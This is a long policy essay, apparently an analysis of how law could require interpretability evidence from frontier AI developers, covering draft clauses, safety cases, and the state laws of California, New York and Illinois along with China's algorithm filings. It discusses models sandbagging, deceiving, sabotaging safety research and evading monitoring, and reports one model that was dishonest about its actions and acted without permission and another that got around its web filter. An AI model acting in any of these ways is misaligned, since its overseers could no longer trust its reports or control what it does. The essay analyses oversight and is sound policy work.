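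Proxy tasks could give regulators a more durable requirement. Before relying on a method, a developer could be required to show that it works on a problem with a known answer, such as finding a goal that someone else planted in a model, or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. This would at least measure how often the method catches one kind of case. DeepMind warns that a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to represent. A lie detector that only detects explicit thoughts like "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark made up of such thoughts and fail on a model that deceives strategically.

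Not everyone in the field accepts the pragmatic turn. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so before inventing their theories. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later forum post, also criticises judging interpretability by results on chosen safety tasks. DeepMind itself says it can't rule out that the more ambitious approach will succeed, given time and investment, and doesn't want that work to stop. If it did succeed, regulators might be slow to recognise it under a law that accepted only methods with a record on today's proxy tasks.

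## Should a rule ask for disclosure or for a result?

A law can control a dangerous activity by prescribing a method, such as fitting every boiler with a particular safety valve. It can instead require a result, such as keeping a chimney's emissions below a limit, and let the factory decide how to achieve it. Or it can make each firm study its own hazards, write a plan for managing them and keep records showing it followed the plan. Scholars call this last approach management-based regulation. It works best where firms know their hazards better than the regulator does and the hazards vary a lot.

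Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI. They consider fixed barriers, like the guardrails on a road, unrealistic for a digital technology. General-purpose models make the problem worse because the same model may write software and discuss virology. No prescribed method fits all those uses, and a regulator that set a required result for each use would have trouble checking whether the model achieved it.

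Others would rather regulate results. *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, from the American think tank R Street, endorses the slogan "Regulate performance, not process." On that view, an interpretability mandate looks like a mistake because it concerns how a developer inspects its model, not whether the model hurts anyone. This is a good objection for most software, but the result that matters most for frontier models is a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so a regulator who wants to act beforehand has to measure a proxy.

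The earlier interpretability proposals call for different kinds of rule. Amodei's 2025 rule is lighter than management-based regulation, because a developer would have to report its practices but not plan anything. ARI (2026) proposes management-based regulation with minimum standards. Hubinger wanted to require a result, a demonstrated understanding of the model, by whatever method worked. A statute that named sparse autoencoders would prescribe a method, and DeepMind's disappointment with them shows how quickly that choice could prove to be a poor one.

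*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier rules should often concern a developer's procedures more than the properties of one model. It also argues that the main task of such rules, at least for now, is arguably to reduce uncertainty about the risks. By that standard, a rule that never stops a release can still be worth having if regulators learn about the risks from the filings.

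### Three ways to write the clause

The differences are easier to see in legal wording. These clauses are illustrations, not extracts from any bill.

A disclosure clause could require the developer to publish, before releasing a covered model, a statement of whether it examined the model's internals. If it did, the statement would have to name the methods, the model versions examined, what the developer looked for, what it found, and how each method performed on models with known flaws. If it did not, the statement would have to give the reason.

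> *Illustrative motive clause.* If the case for releasing a covered model depends on a claim about what the model would try to do, the developer must submit relevant evidence from the model's internals, including any evidence against the claim. A test result depends on such a claim if the developer cannot rule out that the model underperformed on purpose.

A detection clause, for example, could require a developer to test its methods for examining a covered model's internals before releasing the model. An independent laboratory would plant flaws in copies of the model, and the developer would have to show that its methods detect at least 90% of those flaws and wrongly flag no more than 5% of copies without planted flaws. The developer would then have to apply the same methods to the model itself and report the results.

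| Clause | What the developer files | What the regulator checks | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A public statement, possibly very short | Whether the statement is complete and true | Filing nothing, or something false or incomplete |
| Motive | The argument for release, with internal evidence attached | Which claims depend on motives, and whether the evidence bears on them | Making such a claim without internal evidence, or withholding findings against it |
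| Detection | Results on the planted flaws, then results on the real model | The independent laboratory's records and the calculation | Releasing the model after missing either figure, or without reporting its scan |

Complying with the disclosure clause takes little effort. A developer that did no interpretability work can comply in two sentences, and one that did a lot has already written most of the filing for its own use. The clause is also easy to update, because a regulator can revise a form far more easily than a legislature can revise a standard.

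A disclosure rule is likely to produce uninformative boilerplate. "We draw on a range of techniques, including analysis of model internals where appropriate" could describe almost any large developer. Naming the items that a statement must contain helps, but companies still have reasons to write in general terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is a single document for both California's frontier AI law and the EU AI Act, and uses "systemic risk" for the risks that each law covers. Using one document saves work, but it probably favours wording that fits both laws over wording that answers a specific question in either. Even a frank statement has no consequences under a disclosure rule, so a developer could report that its methods found two out of ten planted goals and still release the model the next morning.

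The motive clause has more force because it concerns the argument for release. A developer must include internal evidence if it claims that its model wouldn't try to cause a catastrophe, but not if it claims that the model is too weak to cause one or that safeguards would stop it whatever it tried. The clause sets no minimum quality for the evidence, so a developer could attach ten probe results that barely relate to the claim. The regulator would need staff who could recognise this, and the developer would probably dispute their judgement.

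Developers could also rewrite their arguments to avoid mentioning motives, for example by replacing "the model won't sabotage our research" with "our monitoring would catch it". This is an improvement if the monitoring is real, but the new argument can still depend on a claim about motives. A monitor is often another AI model, so somebody has to explain why that model wouldn't help with the sabotage. Capability tests have the same problem, since a model that can sandbag might only look weak. The last sentence of the clause is there for that reason, and would bring many apparently simple capability claims within the rule.

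The detection clause sets a standard for the method but none for the model. If a method that met this standard flagged a problem in the real model, the developer would only have to report it. A stricter version could bar the model's release, but it would also block some harmless models.

Establishing the 90% figure takes many trials. If a method catches a share *c* of planted flaws, and each catch is independent, the chance that it catches all *n* flaws in a test is *c*ⁿ. A method that catches only 37% of flaws would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate below 90% with the same confidence, a developer needs 29 catches in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. If the method misses one flaw, the developer needs 45 catches out of 46. For a frontier developer, each trial means training a flawed copy of a very expensive model. Trials also provide less evidence when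 their flaws are similar, and *AuditBench*'s 56 models had only 14 different behaviours.

Those trials would still measure only how well the method catches planted flaws, not how often it misses naturally arising ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists as an open question whether there is a trade-off between how sophisticated a deception is and how easily investigators can detect it. Training a model for secrecy might even make white-box methods work better. Until researchers answer that question, a regulator can't tell whether crude planted flaws make the test too easy or too hard.

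### A hard gate for the UK

One project proposal would bar AI systems above a high-risk threshold from the UK market unless they had an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate, based on evidence about their internal workings. The proposal has no named author and is a short pitch for a project to design the certificate, not a draft bill or a finished standard. It is useful mainly as an example of how a strict condition on market entry might work.

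A brief Act of Parliament would create the certification requirement and leave the details to secondary legislation. The threshold would follow the EU's definition of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers would need to provide additional evidence for systems that start tasks on their own, modify themselves, delegate work or carry goals from one task to another. To get a certificate, a developer would have to show "causal control over high-risk components", which presumably means being able to change a dangerous behaviour by altering the parts of the model that cause it. The developer would also have to pass checks for deception and sandbagging, show that its evidence held up in unfamiliar conditions, and let accredited examiners inspect the model's parameters in a secure facility. The examiners would keep some tests hidden and rotate them.

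The regulator would refuse a certificate if the evidence was "incomplete, unreliable, or gameable". The developer could then offer a weaker model in the UK or none at all. If the developer ignored the refusal, the government could issue orders to app stores, payment companies and search engines, and as a last resort to internet providers.

Current interpretability evidence is always incomplete, so a regulator who took those words literally would refuse every model above the threshold. Despite the certificate's name, the proposal defines no levels between refusal and approval and gives no figures for either. In practice, it would currently ban frontier models in the UK. Someone could argue for such a ban, but Parliament should debate it as a ban, not as a testing requirement.

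According to the proposal, developers would comply because the UK economy, at about $3.3 trillion, would match the US economy when combined with the EU's. This argument depends on the EU tying market access to similar evidence. If the UK acted alone, some developers might well find it cheaper to leave than to redesign their research around one country's certificate.

A check that applies only before a model reaches British customers would also miss what happens inside the company. A model could sabotage safety research or weaken its developer's monitoring even if no one in Britain ever used it. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. AISI wants to establish best practice with developers first, rather than seek mandates, and that practice might later inform formal standards.

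British politics leaves room for something stricter. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urges a government led by Andy Burnham to keep that promise. But binding regulation needn't include a certificate for interpretability.

The proposed certificate at least tells developers what kinds of evidence to collect, which makes it better than a gate with no stated criteria. According to ARI, the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases in August 2026 on criteria it had not specified. Developers can't prepare evidence for a test that nobody has described, and outsiders can't judge whether the government applied it fairly.

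### Interpretability as one way to make a safety case

A safety case could give internal evidence legal weight without forcing every developer to produce it. The law would require a convincing argument that the model is safe enough, and the developer would choose how to make that argument. In 2024 Anthropic sketched three such arguments for a hypothetical model at AI Safety Level 4, which might be able to cause a catastrophe or sabotage the tests meant to assess it. The sketches use imaginary results, and Anthropic thought that none of the arguments fully succeeded.

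One of them relies mainly on interpretability:

1. The developer applies a sparse autoencoder or a similar tool to every layer and searches for features related to sabotage. A weaker model, which the developer has less reason to distrust, helps to label them.
2. Researchers sort the features by how worrying they are. Deception is of moderate concern, while an intention to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.
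3. Software monitors these features while people use the model, and ends the session if a high-concern feature activates. After more than a handful of such cases, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
4. To check for sandbagging, researchers tell the model that it is in unmonitored use and strengthen features associated with believing a statement. They repeat the tests with the model convinced that it is being tested, and compare the results.
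5. The developer tries its methods on three models that researchers have deliberately made malicious. The worrying features should activate whenever those models misbehave, and suppressing the features should stop the misbehaviour.
6. A red team then builds malicious models and tries to get them past the developer's whole procedure.

The developer also keeps the monitored features out of training, as Anthropic later did with its probe scores.

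Anthropic found many problems with this plan. A feature for harmful intentions might activate when the model writes about a fictional villain such as Voldemort, and too many false alarms would make the monitoring useless. Strengthening a belief might disturb the model so much that it detects something odd. The autoencoder might also miss the feature that matters. To reduce that risk, the developer would measure how few training examples can plant a backdoor, then train the autoencoder on enough data to learn features that rare. Anthropic conceded that this might take an impractical amount of data.

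The red-team exercise and the detection clause would both need a rule on whether a developer passes if it loses a round, improves its methods, and then wins every later round. Unlimited retakes would let the developer fit its methods to the flaws that the red team happens to build, but allowing none would punish it for learning from a failure. The three malicious models are also too few because, as the earlier arithmetic shows, a method that misses most flaws could still catch all three.

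In another of Anthropic's sketches, the developer accepts that the model may be malicious and tries to limit the harm it could do. The developer might allow only certain uses and have a trusted model monitor the output, or test the model in staged situations that it can't distinguish from real use. This approach, called AI control, can work from outputs alone, but Anthropic's version also uses a probe to check whether the model's activations separate the staged situations from real ones. The remaining sketch is about whether a particular stage of training could have given the model a reason to turn malicious.

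A rule that accepted any of these arguments would make interpretability optional, and a developer would use it where it strengthened the case. A developer relying on control might have to restrict its model to a short list of approved uses, which Anthropic notes could reduce revenue and prevent beneficial uses. Good evidence about the model's internals might let the developer relax those limits. The regulator would only have to decide whether the evidence supported a particular argument about a particular model, which is easier than deciding whether interpretability works in general.

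Safety cases take a lot of effort. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot safety case about the misalignment risk of its models at the time, and knew of no similar document from another frontier developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes six months of analysis for Claude Opus 4, which drew on information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine representative routes to catastrophic harm.

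Bowman also concluded that the traditional approach to safety, built on the three pillars of capability, alignment and control, was inadequate for today's models. This complicates the motive clause, which requires a regulator to tell which claims depend on what a model would choose to do. If a real argument combines all three pillars, almost every part of it may depend on motives to some degree.

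A six-month process is also slow relative to the current pace of releases. Zvi points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that in September 2026 OpenAI had already prepared and then cancelled a successor to GPT-6 Astra, when Astra was less than a month old. A law could let developers maintain one safety case and update it for each model, but it would then have to specify which changes require new evidence. Otherwise developers could rely on a finding about one model's internals for several successors without checking whether it still holds.

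OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, proposes starting the process earlier. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation to be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

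Internal evidence could be useful for at least one item in the guidelines. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise tests, and should set thresholds that block further progress. This is a result standard, although the company would choose the thresholds. A developer could measure recognition from the chain of thought or with a probe, and probes become more useful as models like Astra write down less of their reasoning. A company might therefore come to depend on interpretability even if the rule doesn't mention it.

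By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use inside the company and another before it reaches the public. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A critic of OpenAI's safety process had complained that a company can follow such a process perfectly while outsiders learn nothing, because they never see the standard it applies. A legal requirement would have to fix that, either by making the company publish the standard or by giving somebody outside it the power to reject the safety case.

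A developer doesn't always need internal evidence to stop a release. The cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and OpenAI could see both problems in its behaviour. Internal evidence matters more when a model's behaviour looks good and the developer has to explain why anyone should trust that behaviour.

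In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that safety engineering methods carry over easily to advanced AI. Engineers normally begin by defining the system's boundary and operating conditions. Both are hard to define when an agent can start other agents or escape its sandbox. If Long is right, a law requiring a complete safety case would repeat the problem Amodei saw in mandatory scans, because nobody could say what would satisfy it. Accepting a partial case with its gaps stated would be more realistic, but the regulator would have to decide which gaps are tolerable.

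### Rules that tighten when the methods improve

A legislature could start with disclosure and add stricter duties later. The simplest trigger for those duties would be a fixed date, which would also give developers a reason to prepare. But if the science were not ready by then, the government would have to block releases or, more likely, accept poor evidence.

A model's capability could also trigger the duty. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants mandatory national regulation based on capability. The duty would then apply once models became dangerous, whether or not anyone could fulfil it. Anthropic recognised this difficulty in an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, warning that safety at Level 4 might require solving open research problems, such as using interpretability to show mechanistically that a model is unlikely to do something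 catastrophic.

With a validation trigger, a requirement would take effect only after a method passed a stated test, so developers would not have to produce evidence that no method can provide. But the method might never pass, and models could become more dangerous with no requirement in force.

Combining the triggers would avoid some of these problems. For example, a law could apply the disclosure clause to every large developer immediately, and the motive clause once a developer could no longer rule out that its model was able to sabotage tests. The detection clause would take effect a year after an independent laboratory showed that some method reached the 90% and 5% figures on models from two developers. Releasing a dangerous model would then always require an argument, even before the detection clause applied.

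Developers shouldn't control that validation test, because a company could postpone the stricter duty by keeping its best results to itself. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It might be good at designing the test, but a pass would impose a new duty on its founders, so a government laboratory or a publicly funded outside group would be a better judge.

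The definitions would also need regular revision. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a much simpler trigger, the amount of computing used in training. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect less familiar technical properties to be even harder to define. A validation test would depend on several such definitions, including what counts as a flaw and how specific an investigator's answer must be to count as finding one.

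A staged rule should also be able to loosen. If lawmakers had required chain-of-thought monitoring in 2025 because it worked well then, Astra would have weakened the basis for the rule about a year later. A method that passes on one generation of models may fail on the next, particularly if the architecture changes. When that happens, the validation should expire and the detection clause should lapse until a method passes again. The duty to justify the release should stay in force throughout.

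## Do US frontier AI laws already reach interpretability?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a disclosure law for frontier developers, but none of these laws mentions interpretability, explainability or model activations. Developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results, so those that rely on interpretability will sometimes have to write about it. They don't have to disclose whether they examined a model's internals if they made no use of such methods.

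California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The governor then signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin annual audits.

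Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. The laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm to which the model contributes by helping to create or release a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

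That last category is where interpretability could matter most, since behavioural tests are least convincing there.

### What a framework has to cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a "model weight" as a number, adjusted in training, that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". This fairly describes what interpretability researchers study, but the act treats weights only as something a person might steal or tamper with. The other two laws use the same definition for the same purpose.

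Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten topics. Four of them could bring in interpretability:

- **Capability thresholds.** The developer must explain how it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If it uses a probe or a steering experiment to check for sandbagging, that belongs here.
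- **Release decisions.** It must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
- **Internal use.** It must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".
- **Standards and best practices.** It must describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

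The thresholds concern what a model can do. As Hubinger argued in 2023, behavioural tests measure capabilities much better than they show what a model is trying to do. The internal-use topic comes closer to motives, but a developer could cover it by describing how it restricts and monitors its models, without claiming anything about their goals.

The clause on best practices could matter more over time. If a recognised standards body recommended examining a model's internals, every large developer would have to explain how it approaches incorporating that recommendation. A developer could say it has decided not to incorporate it, but even that would give the public information that developers can now leave out.

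New York's version is slightly stricter. *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), the main section of the amended act, requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" the same ten topics. A New York official could reasonably object to a framework that mentioned "analysis of model internals where appropriate" without explaining it further. But developers only have to detail the approach they have chosen, so a detailed account of purely behavioural testing would comply.

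All three laws also require a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

Suppose three large developers release similar models:

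- **The first promises** in its framework to run deception probes before every release. It has to run them and summarise the results. If it skips them, it has broken its own framework and can face a penalty.
- **The second runs the same probes** but leaves them out of its framework. It has to summarise assessments "conducted pursuant to" the framework, so it can argue that the probes were research and that their results don't belong in the report.
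- **The third does no interpretability work.** It has nothing to summarise, and no clause in any of the three laws requires it to disclose this or give a reason.

The first developer has told the public the most and taken on the most legal risk. It can later drop its promise to use a method, but it must then publish the changed framework within 30 days and justify the change. This protects against a developer quietly abandoning a method, but only if it chose to promise that method in the first place.

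The penalties are modest. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the $500 million revenue cut-off, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### Leaving out bad news

The three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. The prohibition covers statements made anywhere, not only in the required documents, and could reach interpretability evidence that a developer would prefer to omit.

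Suppose a developer's transparency report states that tests found no sign that its model would try to escape the developer's control, but the model did try to escape when the developer's own researchers suppressed its recognition of tests. Anthropic has suppressed test recognition in this way in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out that experiment could make the report's statement misleading even if every behavioural test had gone well. Like the penalty for breaking a framework, the rule against misleading statements can put a developer in a safer legal position if it never runs the experiment, because the laws exempt statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

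The word "reasonable" could eventually support a demand for interpretability evidence. If most large developers examined a model's internals before making claims about its motives, an attorney general could argue that a claim based on behaviour alone was unreasonable. That argument would be difficult today because interpretability methods often miss planted goals. It would become easier if the methods improved, even without a change to the law.

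Employees may be the most likely source of such a case. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general. An interpretability researcher whose findings were removed from a system card might well qualify for this protection. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

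### When a model deceives its developer

In all three laws, a "critical safety incident" can occur without anyone being harmed. The term includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer could find such a case through interpretability. California gives the developer 15 days to report the incident after discovering it. Illinois allows 72 hours after the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and New York's wording is nearly the same. A probe that flags deception is unlikely to establish a reasonable belief by itself, because probes raise false alarms. A flag together with a log showing that the model had disabled a monitor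 probably would.

Most of the examples in Anthropic's system cards would probably not qualify, because the duty is meant for much worse events. For example, Claude Mythos 5 got around its web filter during a test, but fetching a forbidden web page doesn't obviously increase the risk of a catastrophe.

None of the laws requires developers to use the best available method of detecting deception, or any particular method. Anthropic's 2026 proposal for federal law has the same weakness.

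Developers must also send a state office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the office could receive interpretability findings about an unreleased model without the public ever seeing them. But the duty covers "any assessment" and doesn't require a particular kind.

### Who checks?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of SB 53 supports this. The act requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but gives the office no power to inspect a model or demand the data behind a summary.

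Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond the other two states. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. This requirement addressed an earlier objection from John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, who had said that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

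The audit required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* concerns compliance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and transparency, describe material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. If a framework promises deception probes before each release, the auditor should check that the developer ran them. The auditor need not assess whether the probes were effective or whether the developer should have promised something better.

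An auditor may "access all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the clause doesn't clearly give an auditor white-box access to the model. To verify that a developer ran a probe, an auditor would need the logs and results, and perhaps the code. It is much harder to argue that the auditor needs to run new probes on the model's activations, because that would test the model more than the developer's compliance. A developer could still allow this voluntarily.

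The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial accounts and internal controls, but not for deciding whether a sparse autoencoder's features mean what their labels suggest. TechNet, a technology industry group, warned legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This worry is reasonable when a developer's framework is vague. It is much less of a problem when the developer has promised something specific, such as running a named probe on every transcript from post-training, because an auditor can check that without settling any scientific dispute.

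A developer facing an audit has a reason to avoid specific promises about interpretability, because a vague one such as "We use interpretability where appropriate" is almost impossible to breach. A regulator that wanted useful audits would probably have to require more specific frameworks first.

The auditor must describe in its report the methods it used and the nature of the information it reviewed. The developer must publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Readers may learn whether the auditor examined any internal evidence, even though the law doesn't require such evidence. A bill in the New York State Senate would likewise add third-party verification of developers' compliance with their own frameworks.

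New York already has a power that could matter more. The amendment in New York State Senate (2026) lets the office within the Department of Financial Services that administers the RAISE Act consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The examples are information after a critical incident, plans for sharing information, and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is explicitly not exhaustive.

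The office could plausibly use this power to impose something close to the disclosure clause sketched in the previous section, without a vote by the legislature. A developer might argue that the power covers only information it already has, but it already knows whether it used a method. Requiring a developer to run a scan, or to reach a particular result, would go well beyond reporting and publication.

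California has nothing comparable. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year starting in 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." California would probably have to amend the act to add a question about interpretability.

### What developers have published

Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the framework as covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. The announcement doesn't mention interpretability, and it repeats Anthropic's objection to writing particular technical approaches into law.

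Anthropic separates this compliance document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary and which may go further than the law. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July and has a section on the Frontier Safety Roadmap. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the roadmap as a public list of specific security, alignment, safeguards and policy goals for the coming months and years. Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable".

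In a roadmap entry dated 19 October 2026, Anthropic reports that interpretability methods "have become an important part of our overall alignment assessment methodology". The entry is listed under the goal "Upholding Claude's Constitution", which refers to the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company's 2026 system cards are consistent with this statement.

The roadmap is a weaker commitment than a legal framework because Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them. For example, another entry describes an automated system for finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the system's findings were more substantial overall than those from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. This was "the test we set", so Anthropic marked the goal as complete and removed it. It did not need any outsider to agree, though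 its judgement may well have been right.

California could try to enforce Anthropic's roadmap under SB 53, which penalises a large developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". The law defines such a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, so the attorney general could argue that parts of the Responsible Scaling Policy and its roadmap qualify. Anthropic would reply that it has published a separate framework for this purpose, and would probably have the better argument. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is a stronger basis for enforcement. If Anthropic claimed that interpretability was important to its assessments of catastrophic risk when it was not, the false claim could be a violation even though using interpretability was voluntary.

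Companies can organise their compliance quite differently. OpenAI, for example, uses a single framework for California and the EU. SB 53 gives developers topics to cover but no list of methods, which makes their frameworks difficult to compare. If OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI left interpretability out of a framework, a reader couldn't tell whether the company had done no such work or had chosen not to promise any.

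The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how to implement SB 53 and laws like it. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. Singer and colleagues see this as a way to avoid both acting too early, which could entrench bad policies, and acting too late, which could leave people exposed to serious risks. The evidence that companies disclose now would help legislators write better rules later.

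This is a good argument for a light rule on interpretability, because it doesn't depend on the methods being reliable. But legislators would need to know which developers look inside their models, how well the methods detect flaws planted to test them, and what the methods have missed. SB 53 doesn't reliably provide any of this information, because the developers with the least to report can stay silent.

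Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also conclude that the state needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So they are more positive about SB 53 than Americans for Responsible Innovation, but the two agree that verification is underdeveloped. (Two of the study's writers have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject, one to the California Office of Emergency Services and one to Anthropic.)

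### Federal law and the state template

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. All three states also let developers comply by following federal rules that the state has designated as equivalent. This option covers only critical safety incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it covers the whole act, provided that the federal regime includes comparable independent audits and incident reporting. None of the conditions concerns interpretability, so a federal regime could qualify without mentioning it.

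The state laws may also shape federal law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". If Congress copied the template, federal law would have the same gap on interpretability. Adding Amodei's 2025 proposal would take about one sentence, requiring the framework to describe how the developer uses interpretability or to state that it does not.

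In the table, "implied" means that the text never names interpretability but a general duty would cover it when a developer relies on it.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Relevant duty | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments, make no misleading statements | Implied |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar to California, with a framework "in detail"; the state office may add reporting requirements | Implied; the office could plausibly ask about it |
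| Illinois SB 315 | Signed; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Similar to California, plus an annual independent audit of compliance | Implied; the auditor would check any promise to use it |
| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Voluntary; updated in October 2026 | None in law beyond the ban on misleading statements | Named |

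## What does China's filing system make companies explain?

Unlike the American laws, which don't require developers to explain how their models work, China's rules have required companies to explain their algorithms since March 2022. The rules first covered systems that recommend videos or rank search results, and later generative AI. Companies comply by describing how they built the system and how data moves through it, which they can do without interpretability research.

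### What goes into a filing

The filing duty began with rules on recommendation algorithms, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). They apply to online services that use algorithms to generate content, personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches or dispatch work. A provider must file if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", but the rules don't define either phrase. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the authorities in practice apply the duty to every AI service open to the public, including chatbots and image generators developed abroad.

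Providers must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, within 10 working days of launching a service. The filing gives the provider's name, the service's form and field, and the type of algorithm, and includes a self-assessment report and a text for publication. A separate article requires providers to tell the public the basic principles, purposes and "main operational mechanisms" of their algorithms.

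Outsiders can read the published text but not the self-assessment. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) of the Carnegie Endowment used the registry's user manual to work out part of what the regulator receives. They found that the form asked for the name and source of each training dataset and whether the algorithm used biometric data. They saw no sign that companies had to hand over code or give officials direct access to the algorithm. Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, based on the same manual, adds that the dataset fields were optional and that the form limited the description of the algorithm to 200 characters. The self-assessment could be a file of up to 20 megabytes, so any detailed explanation was probably there.

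Pi and colleagues examined the official self-assessment templates, which differ for seven types of algorithm. For example, companies have to explain how a recommendation service keeps its content diverse, and they have to cover model and data security for a generative service.

The national or provincial office then has 30 working days to respond. If the materials are complete, it must accept the filing and issue a number, which the provider displays in its app or on its website. The provisions set no standard for how informative an explanation must be. Officials can also carry out a security assessment, for which the provider must give them the technical help and data they need.

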